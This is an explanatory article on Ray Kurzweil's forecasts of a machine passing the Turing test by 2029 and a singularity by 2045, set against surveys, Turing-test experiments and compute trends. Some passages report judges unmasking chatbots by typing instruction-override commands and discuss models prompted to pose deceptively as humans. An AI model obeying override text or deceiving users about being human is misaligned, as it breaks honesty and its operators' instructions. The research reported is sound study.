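# Ray Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 forecasts on the Lex Fridman Podcast (2022)

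## The interview and where its dates came from

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has made dated forecasts about artificial intelligence since the 1990s. On 17 September 2022 he appeared on episode 321 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, in which Fridman, a computer scientist, interviews guests at length. Kurzweil repeated his forecasts that a computer would pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, that human brains would connect to the cloud in the 2030s, and that a singularity would come by 2045. Ten weeks later OpenAI's release of ChatGPT turned systems that had mostly interested specialists into a consumer product.

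In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. Human-level AI, which Kurzweil also calls artificial general intelligence or AGI, means AI that matches people across the range of mental work. Kurzweil has tended to treat passing the test and reaching human-level AI as one milestone. In a late 2016 debate, reproduced in Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, he argued that a machine could not pass a valid Turing test with language tricks and would need the full range of human intelligence.

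Kurzweil became known for building machines that recognise patterns. In 1974 he founded a company that developed the first software able to read print in any normal typeface, and in 1976 he introduced a machine that read books aloud to blind people. His speech-recognition company released its first product in 1987. Google hired him in 2012 to work on machine learning and language, and he still worked there when he spoke to Fridman.

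Kurzweil told Fridman that he began forecasting to time his products and had not set out to be a futurist. He attempted character recognition in the 1970s because it needs little computation, and waited until the 1980s for speech recognition, which needs more. He later wrote a series of books about his forecasts, including *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). At the time of the interview he was finishing *The Singularity Is Nearer*, which came out in 2024.

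### The three forecasts

Two public machine-made transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil* agree on the wording of the forecasts. "A key thing is 2029," Kurzweil said, "when computers will pass the Turing test." He wanted a harder test than Turing's. Turing had written of five minutes of questioning, which Kurzweil recalled as fifteen. Kurzweil said a valid test "goes for hours, not just a few minutes", and the judge has to know what computers can and cannot do. He allowed that it might take days or weeks to be convinced. A wager with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor commits him to a detailed version of the rules. If a machine passed, he would consider it conscious, though he called this a philosophical belief that nobody can prove.

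Kurzweil expected the second step in the 2030s, "when we can actually connect our neocortex" to computers. The neocortex is the outer layer of the brain, where he locates thinking. Holding up his phone, he said it would be "pretty stupid" without its connection to the cloud, and he expected a connected brain to gain in the same way. He said existing implants were too slow for this and looked to cell-sized robots to carry the signals.

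The third forecast builds on the second. Once people can extend their brains with computers, the added part keeps growing with computing power, and by 2045 "we'll be able to multiply our intelligence many millions fold". Kurzweil calls this the singularity. He borrowed the word from physics, where an outside observer cannot tell what happens inside a singularity. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) traces the term to conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, and credits the novelist Vernor Vinge with popularising it before Kurzweil did. Some writers use it for a sudden explosion in which AI redesigns itself. Kurzweil rejected that picture in an October 2024 conversation, included in the transcript collection *Ray Kurzweil*. He expects exponential growth without a sudden jump, and he expects people to be part of it.

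Both dates are much older than the interview. Kurzweil said in the 2016 debate that his first book had given a range around 2029 and that he settled on 2029 itself in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. His predictions for that year have varied. *'Human' machines*, a March 1999 Christian Science Monitor article on that book, reported his claim that by 2029 it would be possible to scan a person's brain in full detail and re-create its processes in a computer. The 2045 date comes from *The Singularity Is Near*, where he derived it from trends in computing. He has kept that date too, but the gain in intelligence he associates with it has changed from a billion-fold in 2016 to many millions-fold in 2022 and a million-fold in March 2025.

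### Language models in September 2022

Kurzweil and Fridman had in mind large language models, neural networks that are trained to predict text and can then converse and write. Kurzweil named two: OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, and Google's conversational model, LaMDA. He used GPT-3 to illustrate his point about timing and said its predecessor, GPT-2, "didn't work" because there wasn't yet enough computing power. He estimated that LaMDA had about 100 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and thought the human brain had only somewhat more.

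Kurzweil expected a large language model to pass the Turing test in 2029, "but they have to go beyond what they're doing now". He said they were weak at reasoning in several steps. He described asking a model how many legs ten elephants have and getting the correct answer, forty, then asking about eleven elephants and getting an answer that showed no grasp of the question.

Three months before the episode, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that he believed LaMDA was sentient. Kurzweil, who also worked at Google, mentioned the case without naming Lemoine and said he did not share that view. He expected the belief to spread as engineers removed the models' faults, and said that by 2029 "a large fraction of people" would think the models were conscious.

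### Whether AI experts agreed with him

Kurzweil offered Fridman one piece of outside support for his 2029 forecast: "AI experts now basically agree with me." He said Stanford University was alarmed by his 1999 book and held an international conference that year, where it polled the AI experts who came. On average they expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 100 years, and a fifth of them thought it would never happen. By his account, later polls gave earlier dates, with 2042 a year before the interview and 2030 a few weeks before it.

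Stanford did host a meeting on the theme of his book, a public symposium that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held on 1 April 2000 under the title "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". The Technium's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, by Kevin Kelly, one of the speakers, gives the same month and organiser. The Integrity Papers' *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), a long account that an attendee wrote four days after the event, describes an overflow crowd of 700 to 800 and a panel, including Kurzweil, that Hofstadter had picked for its sympathy to the idea of machine minds. It does not mention a poll. If the organisers asked for a show of hands, they were polling a general audience at least as much as a group of experts.

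The figures for the poll come from Kurzweil's own retellings, which are inconsistent. In 2016 he gave the consensus as "hundreds of years, if ever", with a quarter answering never. By 2025 he was dating the meeting to 2000, which fits Hofstadter's symposium, and in May 2026 he placed it after the 2005 book. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he added that he alone had said thirty years. But in a talk from the symposium on organism.earth, evidently by the roboticist Hans Moravec, the speaker said that all the speakers had been discussing a timescale of thirty to forty years. AI researchers elsewhere had not settled on a century either. At about the same time, a panel at Carnegie Mellon University, which Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes as mostly true believers, expected computers to reach human reasoning in some fifty years.

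A better-documented poll took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College for the field's fiftieth anniversary. Kurzweil has said that the consensus there was fifty years. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41% of respondents said that computers would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. Opinion was therefore further from Kurzweil's than he remembered, which supports his claim to have been in a minority but weakens his account of opinion moving steadily toward his own. The poll is weak evidence on both points because nobody recorded how many people answered, many were probably students, and some may have taken "every aspect" to include consciousness.

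The two recent figures evidently come from Metaculus, a forecasting website where anyone can register, post predictions and see the combined estimate. Both transcripts of the Lex Fridman Podcast render the name as "Meticulous", and the transcript with fewer lines lacks the figure 2030. His numbers fit a Metaculus question on when the first "weakly general" AI would appear. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) records that the estimate had stayed around the 2040s for a year and then fell to 2033 within a week in April 2022, after new models from OpenAI and Google and a Google DeepMind paper on more efficient training. By the end of October it stood at 2028, so a reading of 2030 in late summer is plausible. Metaculus also ran a question about the forecast itself, *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), and resolved it to June 2030.

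Kurzweil therefore seems to have reported the numbers correctly, but they do not show that AI experts agreed with him. Many of the site's AI forecasters were readers of LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI risk, and Astral Codex Ten raised the concern that members of an insular group were influencing one another's estimates. The estimate had also been 2033 once before, in 2020, and then moved to later dates.

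The question set an easier target than Kurzweil's, too. A single system had to do four things:

- pass a text-based Turing test of the kind the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest, used for its silver award;
- score at least 90% on a set of common-sense puzzles about what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam;
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

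The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the first requirement was the hardest because it was the only one in which someone would be trying to make the machine fail. But that test did not require hours of questioning, as Kurzweil's did. A stricter Metaculus question came close. According to Longterm Wiki, its criteria include general robotic skills and a two-hour test in which judges use text, images and audio and try to unmask the machine. In October 2022 the estimate for that question was 2040. The robotics requirement accounts for some of the delay, so this is not a direct forecast for Kurzweil's test either.

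### Researchers and superforecasters

Surveys that did select for expertise gave later dates. In the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2059 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is much harder than passing a Turing test through conversation, so a researcher could accept the 2059 date and still expect a machine to pass the test in 2029.

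The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) is a closer comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it over four months of 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting contests. One question asked for the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster said 1% and the median expert 3%. The AI specialists said 9%, but there were only five of them. Some participants cited Kurzweil's failed predictions as a reason to expect slower progress.

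Tournament participants also forecast when a system would be able to reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. This is the 2022 forecast closest to what Kurzweil had described to Fridman. The experts' 90% range began in 2029, Kurzweil's date, and the superforecasters' range began in 2035. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range political and economic questions, and there is little evidence that their skill carries over to technology decades away. Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, was less doubtful. In January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it gave a 31% chance that by 2030 a machine would pass an adversarial Turing test against a highly capable human with expert help.

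Metaculus forecasts have since moved earlier. In November 2025, the site's estimate for weakly general AI was February 2027. Its estimate for the stricter question was July 2033, about seven years earlier than its October 2022 estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives much later forecasts for a broader milestone.

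| Forecast | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, September 2022 | Text conversation of several hours with an expert judge | By 2029 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | "Weakly general" AI: four tests, one a text-based Turing test | 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | Two-hour adversarial test, plus robotics and other skills | 2040 |
| Tournament, October 2022 | Two-hour adversarial test, plus knowledge, programming and a video game | Experts 2046; superforecasters 2060 |
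| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2059 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts 2050; superforecasters 2047, assuming it comes this century |

*Except for Kurzweil's, the dates are medians or even-odds estimates.*

A machine could pass for human in conversation and still fall short of a good surveyor or tax lawyer. A very capable machine could also fail a Turing test. Kurzweil told TWiT that an AI taking the test would have to hide how much it knew and how fast it worked, or the judge would spot it at once. In the same conversation he defined AGI as a single system that matches the specialists in every field, and kept 2029 as its date. That definition is much closer to the 2026 panel's milestone than to the test he described to Fridman,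 and his date for it is about two decades earlier than the panel's.

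## Human-level AI by 2029 and the progress of language models

Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has written rules because he bet on it. In 2002 Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet against him. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) gives the stake as $20,000. The non-profit Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the winner picks a charity to receive the money.

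### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) lays down the procedure:

1. A committee of three organises the test. Kurzweil and Kapor each take a seat or name someone to fill it, and those two members choose the third.
2. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils". The foils are strangers to the judges, and their job is to come across as human.
3. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours apiece. That makes eight hours for each judge and 24 hours in all. The computer and the foils may invent life stories.
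4. Each judge marks every candidate as human or machine, then ranks the four from least to most human.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. Its median rank must also equal or exceed the median rank of at least two of the three foils. The ranking matters because a judge may mark all four candidates as human, so a computer could convince the judges and still seem the least human of the four. Chance plays a large part in any one trial. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition nine times in sixteen. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how to combine the results.

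Kurzweil wins if a computer passes the test before the end of 2029. The foundation may hold earlier sessions if someone pays for them, and a final one is due in 2029. On the human side, the rules exclude anyone who boosts their intelligence with an implant or an external computer, so a judge could not ask another AI for help.

Kurzweil told Fridman that even an average engineer might not be a good enough judge. The committee chooses the judges under the wager's rules. Kapor's side would have strong reason to insist on experts, but the rules do not require them.

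Kapor (2002) argued in *Why I Think I Will Win* that people have bodies, senses and feelings, and that most of what they learn from experience is tacit knowledge that nobody has written down. In his view, a machine that learned from scanned books, as Kurzweil proposed, would never acquire this knowledge, and a smart judge could expose the machine by asking about it. Kapor allowed that a computer might get a perfect SAT score or win the quiz show *Jeopardy*, since he thought both depended on recalling facts. He also pointed to AI's record of broken promises, including the expert systems of the 1980s, which worked only on narrow subjects.

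In *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"*, Kurzweil (2002) called the point about book learning Kapor's most compelling. He answered that machines would have bodies, real or virtual, and would learn by dealing with people and by watching human interaction online. He expected engineers to build such machines by working out how the brain operates and copying its methods. He also accepted that the test is harder for a machine than for a person, because a machine must invent a human past, and an invented past is harder to defend than a real one. He concluded that a machine would need greater than human intelligence to pass.

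Language models learned mainly from text, which is closer to the approach Kapor had dismissed, and building them did not require reverse-engineering the brain first.

### Turing tests of language models

For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers and analysed 1,023 rounds of the test. In each round, a judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. Random guessing would pick the machine half the time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person, and Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which suggests that most judges were paying attention.

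Both language models had instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and doesn't know much about the world. With only an instruction to seem human, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36% and Llama's to 38%.

Most judges made small talk, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective ways to identify the machine. Judges did best when they wrote something strange or typed a command meant to make a chatbot ignore its instructions. These results bear on Kapor's argument because they show that a model with no human experience could discuss human experience well enough to fool most people for a few minutes.

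Jones and Bergen's judges had only a few minutes per round, whereas the wager gives each judge two hours with every candidate. The typical round had eight messages. The judges were ordinary people with no reward for a correct answer, and Jones and Bergen suggest that recruiting experts or offering rewards might change the result. Their data give only limited support to Kurzweil's demand for a knowledgeable judge, since people who knew more about language models were not consistently better at spotting them. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) cites an earlier online test in which familiarity with such models did help. The paper proposes a preliminary round to select as judges the people who are best at telling machines from humans.

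Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, ran an easy and a harder test on the same small model, a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. In the easy test, a participant chatted with one partner for two minutes. In the harder one, a judge chatted with a person and the model side by side for five minutes, and both humans earned a bonus if the judge was right. When the model was told to act human, participants identified it in 44% of the easy tests and 71% of the harder ones. The tests differed in length, format and pay, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. Results for such a small model are also weak evidence about the leading ones.

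Rahimov and colleagues describe two other experiments in which the machine usually failed to pass as human. Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and their judges identified GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten tests of about seven minutes each on WhatsApp, and judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of them.

| Test | Machine | Judges identified it | Main gaps from the wager |
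|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 with a persona | 27% | Five minutes; ordinary judges; no reward |
| Rahimov and colleagues, easy test | Small Llama model with a persona | 44% | Two minutes; no human to compare |
| Rahimov and colleagues, harder test | Small Llama model with a persona | 71% | Five minutes; one human to compare |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 97% | One human to compare; an older model |
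| Restrepo Echavarría | ChatGPT-4 | 90% | Seven minutes; only ten tests |

The experiment without a time limit comes closest to the long conversation Kurzweil wanted, and its result favours Kapor. But the model it tested was several generations old by late 2026, and there is little evidence on newer models. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the many proposed tests of general intelligence, but its entry for the Turing test cited only evidence from earlier GPT models.

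Forecasters have mostly backed Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users about the wager in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 their combined estimate gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. At about the same time, the median forecast for a similar test in Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, only months before the wager's deadline. *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold, gave him a 60% chance in July 2025. It pays out in his favour only if the foundation declares him the winner, so traders also had to consider whether anyone would enter a suitable machine.

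### Failing by seeming too capable

A strong model could lose the wager for reasons other than a lack of intelligence. It might give itself away by knowing too much and answering too quickly, as Kurzweil has pointed out. It might also admit to being an AI, because developers train their models to be honest. One user commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* argued that no one will ever train an AI to lie as much as the test demands, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules.

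The first part of that argument looks too strong. A page of instructions was enough to make GPT-4.5 pose as a teenager for five minutes, and Jones and Bergen note that developers could train a model to behave that way by default. Maintaining the persona for two hours with a judge looking for contradictions would be harder. In his 2025 interview with TWiT, Kurzweil listed a consistent personality among the things AI couldn't quite manage yet.

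This makes a pass under the wager's rules much stronger evidence about intelligence than a failure. A pass would be strong evidence of broad ability, because the judges can ask about anything for two hours, but a machine that failed might have failed only at pretending to be human. A pass in a short test is also weak evidence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with and without its persona, yet the persona doubled its success rate. Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of rounds, and when they chose a witness as the human because it lacked knowledge, they tended to be right. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems and is not a direct test of intelligence.

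### From elephants' legs to the Riemann hypothesis

Kurzweil told Fridman that language models in 2022 were poor at mathematics and at chains of reasoning, in which one result feeds into the next. These weaknesses offer a more direct way to judge progress. In his example, a model could say that ten elephants have 40 legs but seemed not to understand the same question about eleven. Both questions require recalling that an elephant has four legs and then multiplying. A model that can answer only the first has probably reproduced a familiar sum without working it out.

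By December 2026 the leading models had overcome that weakness. In July the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had earned full marks at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also earned full marks. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. A long proof is a severe test of chained reasoning because one false step can invalidate it.

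METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures performance on tasks closer to ordinary work. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that the figure had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. Most of the tasks also involve software and have answers that can be checked.

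ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can cope with the unfamiliar by putting it in a game-like environment with no written instructions, where it has to discover the goal and how the environment works. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. In September, according to the AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and on 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median person. The foundation cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

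The jump from 62.7% to 99.9% also helps in judging Kurzweil's prediction that a language model would pass the Turing test if such models went beyond what they were doing in 2022. The leading systems of 2026 are still built around language models. Developers have added tools, memory and training that rewards long chains of reasoning, and models can now call on other programs, as Kurzweil told TWiT. He was right about the kind of system, but his condition was so loose that almost any improvement would have met it.

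Some abilities still lag, including knowing when to decline a question. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model above. Not all leading models have this weakness, since the firm had found a rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon a month earlier.

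Language models are also still unreliable at physical work. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, again GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. Specialised systems do better on narrow jobs. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. That was a proof of concept on one kind of task, and human-level AI in Kurzweil's sense would need the same reliability across a great many.

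### How Kurzweil's measure changed

Kurzweil has kept the year 2029 while raising the standard that a machine must meet by then. In 2022, the standard he discussed with Fridman was a long text conversation. In June 2024 he told Science Friday, in *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), that by 2029 AI would pass the Turing test and also reach AGI, which he described as a computer that can do anything a human can do. By 2025 he required expert skill in every field at once. In an early 2026 conversation on the Moonshots podcast, he set the standard at expertise across thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them, a standard that no human meets.

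Kurzweil's change of criteria makes his forecast harder to meet, although such changes usually make a forecast easier to meet. The change still complicates any verdict, because AI in 2029 could satisfy the terms of the wager or his current definition of AGI without satisfying both.

He has also begun to describe success in terms of general agreement. He told TWiT that he had expected about five years of disputed claims that AI had passed the Turing test before everyone accepted that it had, and he thought that period had already begun. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him applying the same idea to AGI in the Moonshots conversation, where he said that "we really won't be convinced in 2026" but that everyone would be by 2029.

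Kurzweil's prediction that claims of human-level AI would be disputed has held up so far. In March 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Fridman on the podcast that AGI had already arrived. Kahn (2026) observed in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI'* that the term has no universally accepted definition. Huang repeated the claim in September after the release of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." According to the AGI Society, neither man defined AGI or specified a test for it.

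Kurzweil's own comments were more cautious. His Moonshots (2026) interview, recorded on 4 May, is titled *Why AGI Is Close but Not Here Yet*. He told Science Friday that AGI means doing anything a human can do. If so, it includes physical work, and his date depends partly on how fast robots improve, which a typed conversation would not test.

### Whether people will think AI is conscious

Kurzweil's other forecast for 2029 was that a large fraction of people would think language models conscious. He expected this to raise the question of what people owe to such a machine. He thought the machine would differ from a human in that someone could switch it off, store a copy and later bring it back.

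In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expected that a significant proportion of researchers, and possibly a majority, would relatively soon regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness. This is a weaker belief than the one Kurzweil forecast, because a serious candidate may turn out not to be conscious. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said that AIs are not conscious, but he described a "growing chorus" of people who argue that they are or soon could be. He warned that this view would shake the foundations of society if it became widespread.

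Suleyman's alarm supports Kurzweil's claim that the belief would spread, though neither Suleyman nor Shevlin estimated how much of the public holds it. Kurzweil never specified what counts as a "large fraction," so even a good opinion poll in 2029 may not settle whether he was right.

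## The computing trends behind the forecasts and the 2045 date

Kurzweil reached his dates by extrapolating trends in computing. He calls the general pattern the law of accelerating returns: people use each generation of technology to build the next, so the power of information technology grows exponentially. When one way of building computers reaches its limits, he expects another to take over.

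### The two charts

Kurzweil showed two charts on the Lex Fridman Podcast. One traced price-performance, the number of calculations per second that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, from 1939 to 2021. It started with an early German computer and continued through relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. The vertical axis was logarithmic, so the nearly straight line meant exponential growth. Kurzweil dislikes calling this trend "Moore's law" because it began decades before Gordon Moore's company, Intel, was founded.

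The other chart showed training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, from 2010 to 2022. Kurzweil said it had doubled every six months, which matches what Jaime Sevilla and colleagues reported in 2022. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from Epoch AI, the research group Sevilla directs, restates the finding as growth of about four times a year. At that rate, training compute increases 17-million-fold over twelve years.

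Training compute grew 17-million-fold in those years partly because computing became cheaper and partly because developers spent more, buying many more chips and running them for longer. Kurzweil acknowledged this to Fridman, saying that training had become "a greater investment" because compute was growing faster than its cost was falling.

Both trends have continued. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that price-performance grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Three years is a short period for a trend, but the rate is the same over a longer one. Nvidia's GB300, on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016.

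Training compute has grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, it has risen fivefold a year for leading language models since 2020, while the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. This implies that compute per dollar has risen about 1.4-fold a year, close to the figure for chips.

Spending cannot keep growing at this rate until 2045. If a model cost $10 million to train in 2022, a comparable model in 2045 would cost more than $30 quintillion, roughly 300,000 times the world's current annual output. For now, spending is still rising. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You estimates that the company spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

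### Chips, spending, software and reasoning

Kurzweil told Fridman that software gains multiply hardware gains. If a better training method halves the computation a model needs, and the developer also doubles the computation, the effect is the same as using four times the computation with the old method.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a best guess that better software, which includes better training data, cuts the computation needed for a given level of ability about tenfold each year. The range is wide, from twofold to fiftyfold. Combining this estimate with the trends in compute and cost gives a rough division of recent progress:

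| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of combined growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computation | 1.4-fold | 9% (6–16%) |
| Higher spending | 3.5-fold | 32% (23–54%) |
| Better software and data | 10-fold (2- to 50-fold) | 59% (30–71%) |

*Shares are on a logarithmic scale, because the factors multiply. The ranges reflect only the uncertainty about software.*

An older estimate gives software a smaller share. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an analysis of hundreds of language models in which algorithms made training about 22,000 times more efficient over ten years, while training compute grew about 10 million times. Those figures put software's share near 40%. On either estimate, the price-performance trend that Kurzweil has followed for decades contributed the least.

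The division is less clear than the table suggests, because some software gains appear only at large scale. One experiment compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Some apparent software progress therefore came from spending more on computation.

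Training models to reason counts as software in the table, and developers have published too little data to separate it out. One comparison suggests its effect was large. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training. GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding.

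Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that, on three of four measures, reasoning models brought a one-time jump and then progress two to three times as fast as before. Those three measures focus heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

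Progress in initial training has also sped up. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of how well its models predict unseen text before any reinforcement learning, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that prediction error had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This may not be a new trend. gw (2026) argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up initial training for two years and then applied two years of research at once.

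### The size of a model

Kurzweil also told Fridman that he had expected AI to need a certain amount of information before it became effective. He said that models with 10 billion "bytes" had not worked very well, while models with 100 billion worked fairly well. He used bytes and parameters interchangeably. To explain parameters, he imagined a system with only one, which checks for a trunk and calls anything with a trunk an elephant. More parameters allow a system to make finer distinctions.

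Later models do not support a fixed parameter threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3, and needed about the same training compute. Epoch AI reports that it does substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge. Parameter count was a fair guide to ability when developers trained models in similar ways, but it became a poor one as data and methods improved.

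The comparison with people is weaker still. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If each synapse counts as one parameter, Kurzweil's figure for the brain was about a thousand times too low, though nobody knows whether that is the right way to count.

### How Kurzweil calculated 2045

The 2045 date does not depend on the size of any model. Kurzweil derived it in *The Singularity Is Near* by comparing the world's output of computers with the capacity of human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

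1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. Annual spending on computing, more than $100 billion in 2005, will reach $1 trillion by 2030.
3. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, each year's new computers will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
4. All living human brains together also perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second. In the early 2030s, the world will therefore build the equivalent of all human brainpower every year.
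5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new computers will add a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil thought the change in the early 2030s would be too small to call a singularity, but the change in the mid-2040s would be large enough. AI Impacts objects that he gave no clear reason for setting the threshold at a billion times all human intelligence. If machines matched all of humanity in the early 2030s, that would already seem disruptive.

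The calculation also works only if computing improves much faster than it has. Price-performance would have to rise a billion-fold between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, doubling about every six months rather than the measured rate of about every twenty months.

The steps for the early 2030s have held up better, though for a different reason than Kurzweil gave. By Epoch AI's figures, $1,000 of AI chips could perform about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second at the end of 2025. Even if each of these counts as a full calculation, which is generous to Kurzweil, growth of 49% a year would bring the figure to less than a quarter of his 10¹⁷ by the end of 2032.

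But buyers are spending far more than he assumed. They spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, and the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, annual production would reach 10²⁶ in about 2032, on his schedule, but would cost around $6 trillion a year, six times his estimate.

### The shrinking gain

Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date while reducing the predicted gain from a billionfold to a millionfold, and in January 2026 he mentioned a thousandfold. The billionfold figure, from his 2005 calculation, compares new machines with all of humanity, while the later figures describe how much smarter people will become. Still, at the measured rate, chips take about 17 years to improve by a factor of a thousand, which is the difference between a million and a billion.

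A millionfold increase takes 20 doublings. To fit them between 2022 and 2045, price-performance would have to double about every 14 months, and small changes in that rate have large effects:

| Growth in price-performance | Gain from 2022 to 2045 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 14 months | About 860,000-fold |
| Doubling every 16 months | About 156,000-fold |
| 66% a year (top of Epoch AI's range) | About 115,000-fold |
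| 49% a year (Epoch AI's estimate) | About 10,000-fold |
| 36% a year (bottom of Epoch AI's range) | About 1,200-fold |

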